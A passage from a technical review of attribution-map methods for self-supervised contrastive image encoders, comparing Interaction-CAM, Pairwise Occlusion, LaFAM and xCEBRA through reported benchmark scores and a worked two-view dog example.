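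The measured gains are small and inconsistent. On SimCLRv2 1×, the best Interaction-CAM variant beat the competing activation maps on four of six measures, though its lead on simultaneous insertion was only 0.795 to 0.794. On conditional average drop, where lower is better, the best variant scored 0.332 and the adapted Grad-CAM scored 0.287. On MoCo v3, adding the gradient term to the mean-pooled variant lowered conditional insertion from 0.670 to 0.599, compared with 0.690 for the adapted Grad-CAM.

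*Pairwise Occlusion* addresses redundancy by hiding a random rectangle in both images at once. It repeats this 100 times with rectangles covering 10% to 30% of the image, then converts the resulting similarities into weights with a softmax. Each weight goes only to the rectangle in the image whose remaining high-level features have the smaller length, since that rectangle probably hid more active features.

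Pairwise Occlusion scored worse than simple occlusion in 25 of 30 comparisons across the five encoders. On SimCLRv2 1×, its conditional deletion score was 0.278, compared with 0.217 for simple occlusion, and its conditional average drop was 0.612, compared with 0.295. Three of its five wins were on simultaneous deletion, where maps can score well by marking parts that don't correspond.

Sammani and colleagues blame the flat rectangles, because every pixel in a rectangle gets the same weight. The map therefore can't rank those pixels, which creates plateaus in the insertion and deletion curves. The softmax may contribute too. Similarities of 0.5 and 0.9 get weights that differ only by a factor of 1.5, so where the rectangles happen to fall can matter almost as much as their effect. Hiding regions in both images might still do better with more masks and a direct measure of the drop in similarity.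 The published version takes 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.98 for simple occlusion.

### Activation maps without gradients

Karjauv and Albayrak (2024), in *LaFAM*, leave out both the gradient and the similarity score. LaFAM averages the responses of all $K$ channels in a convolutional layer at each position:

$$\bar{A}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A^k_{ij}$$

It then rescales the result to between 0 and 1 and enlarges it to the size of the image. This takes one forward pass, but the map is coarse because the last layer of a ResNet-50 has only 7 × 7 positions for a 224 × 224 image.

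On SimCLR, the highest point of LaFAM's map lay on the labelled object in 92.1% of a set of ImageNet photographs, compared with 88.3% for RELAX. LaFAM also beat RELAX on all five other measures, for both SimCLR and SwAV. Karjauv and Albayrak gave RELAX 2,048 masks and acknowledge that more masks with smaller cells would improve RELAX's maps.

All these measures assess whether a map is compact or covers the object, so they don't test faithfulness. LaFAM has no explanation target. It gives every channel equal weight, including channels that the projection head ignores and channels that respond to almost every picture. The map shows where the encoder is active, which may differ from the regions that determine its similarity scores.

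### Training for a recoverable map

Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues (2025), in *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning*, change the training. Their method, xCEBRA, analyses recordings of brain cells. It assumes that hidden factors, such as an animal's position, generate the recordings, and its map should show which cells depend on which factor. The training loss adds a penalty on the encoder's derivatives to a contrastive loss:

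$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}} + \lambda\,\|J_f(x)\|_F^2$$

Here $\|J_f\|_F^2$ is the sum of all squared derivatives. After training, the program computes the pseudo-inverse $J_f^{+}$, which turns the encoder's map from cells to factors into one from factors to cells.

The penalty helps, for example, when inputs are redundant. Suppose two cells record the same factor exactly. An encoder could use only the first cell, with derivatives $(1, 0)$, or both equally, with $(0.5, 0.5)$. The penalty is 1 for the first encoder and 0.5 for the second, so training favours using both cells. The pseudo-inverse of $(0.5, 0.5)$ is $(1, 1)$, which correctly connects both cells to the factor. Without the penalty, training could produce the first encoder, whose pseudo-inverse $(1, 0)$ misses the second cell's connection.

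The penalty also discourages erratic slopes. The earlier function $x + 0.01\sin(500x)$ has an average squared slope of 13.5, compared with 1 for $x$ alone, although the two functions never differ by more than 0.01.

Schneider and colleagues prove that the pseudo-inverse identifies which connections are zero, given unlimited data and a fully minimised loss. On simulated data, they measured how well the maps separated real from absent connections, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Their full method scored 98.2%, compared with 87.9% without the penalty. The penalty also raised the score of plain gradient maps from 79.2% to 93.0% in networks trained with ordinary supervision, so the benefit isn't specific to contrastive learning.

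The guarantee doesn't carry over to SimCLR. The guarantee assumes that each observation determines all the hidden factors, but a crop can remove a dog's head and greyscale conversion removes its colour. The map also describes the process that generated the data rather than the encoder. In the two-cell example, $(1, 0)$ faithfully describes an encoder that uses only the first cell, but it is wrong about the brain.

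### Two views of one dog

This example compares the methods on two views of a photograph of a dog on a lawn. View A shows the head and some grass. View B has different colours and shows the head and a paw. A hypothetical encoder ignores colour and adds up one vector per region: $(1, 1, 0)$ for the head, $(1, 0, 0)$ for the paw and $(0, 0, 1)$ for the grass. The first number responds to any part of a dog, the second to faces and the third to grass. Crop training encourages the first kind of response. The vectors are $(1, 1, 1)$ for view A and $(2, 1, 0)$ for view B, and their cosine similarity is 0.775.

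| Method | Question about view A | Head | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient of the similarity | Would strengthening the region improve the match with B? | 0.258 | −0.258 |
| Simple occlusion | How far does the match with B fall without the region? | 0.775 | −0.174 |
| Label-free importance | How much does the region add to the squared length of A's vector? | 2 | 1 |
| RELAX | How similar to A are the masked copies that keep the region? | 0.908 | 0.789 |
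| COCOA with occlusion; corpus B, foil a picture of grass | How far does B's lead over the foil fall without the region? | 1.197 | −0.751 |
| Second-order scores | Which parts of B does the region match? | 2 with the head, 1 with the paw | 0 with either |
| Interaction-CAM, joint activations only | Does the region contain features that are active in both views? | 0.75 | 0 |
| LaFAM, before stretching | How active is the encoder in the region? | 0.67 | 0.33 |

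The scales differ, so only the signs and the ranking within each row are comparable. Label-free importance, RELAX and LaFAM give the grass a positive score because it is part of view A, and view B plays no role in them. The methods that involve view B give the grass zero or a negative score. (Pairwise Occlusion doesn't reduce to one number per region here, but hiding A's grass together with B's paw raises the similarity to 1.)

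Recolouring either view wouldn't change any number in the table, which is correct for an encoder that ignores colour. But a trained encoder keeps some colour information before the projection head, so maps computed from its representation may change with the colours. This applies to LaFAM because it always computes its maps from the encoder's own layers.

Tolerance to crops still affects the results, but only the second-order scores show it. A third of the inner product comes from matching the head in view A with the paw in view B, because the encoder gives both a dog feature. In the other rows, this contribution is merged into the head's score or doesn't appear.

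The methods differ most when the match is perfect. If view B also had the vector $(1, 1, 1)$, the gradient of the similarity would be zero, but second-order scores would still link head to head and grass to grass. COCOA's Input × Gradient map would show 0.385 for the head and −0.385 for the grass, with both numbers coming from the foil. The map would show what separates the dog from a lawn, and replacing the foil with a picture of a cat could change it completely.
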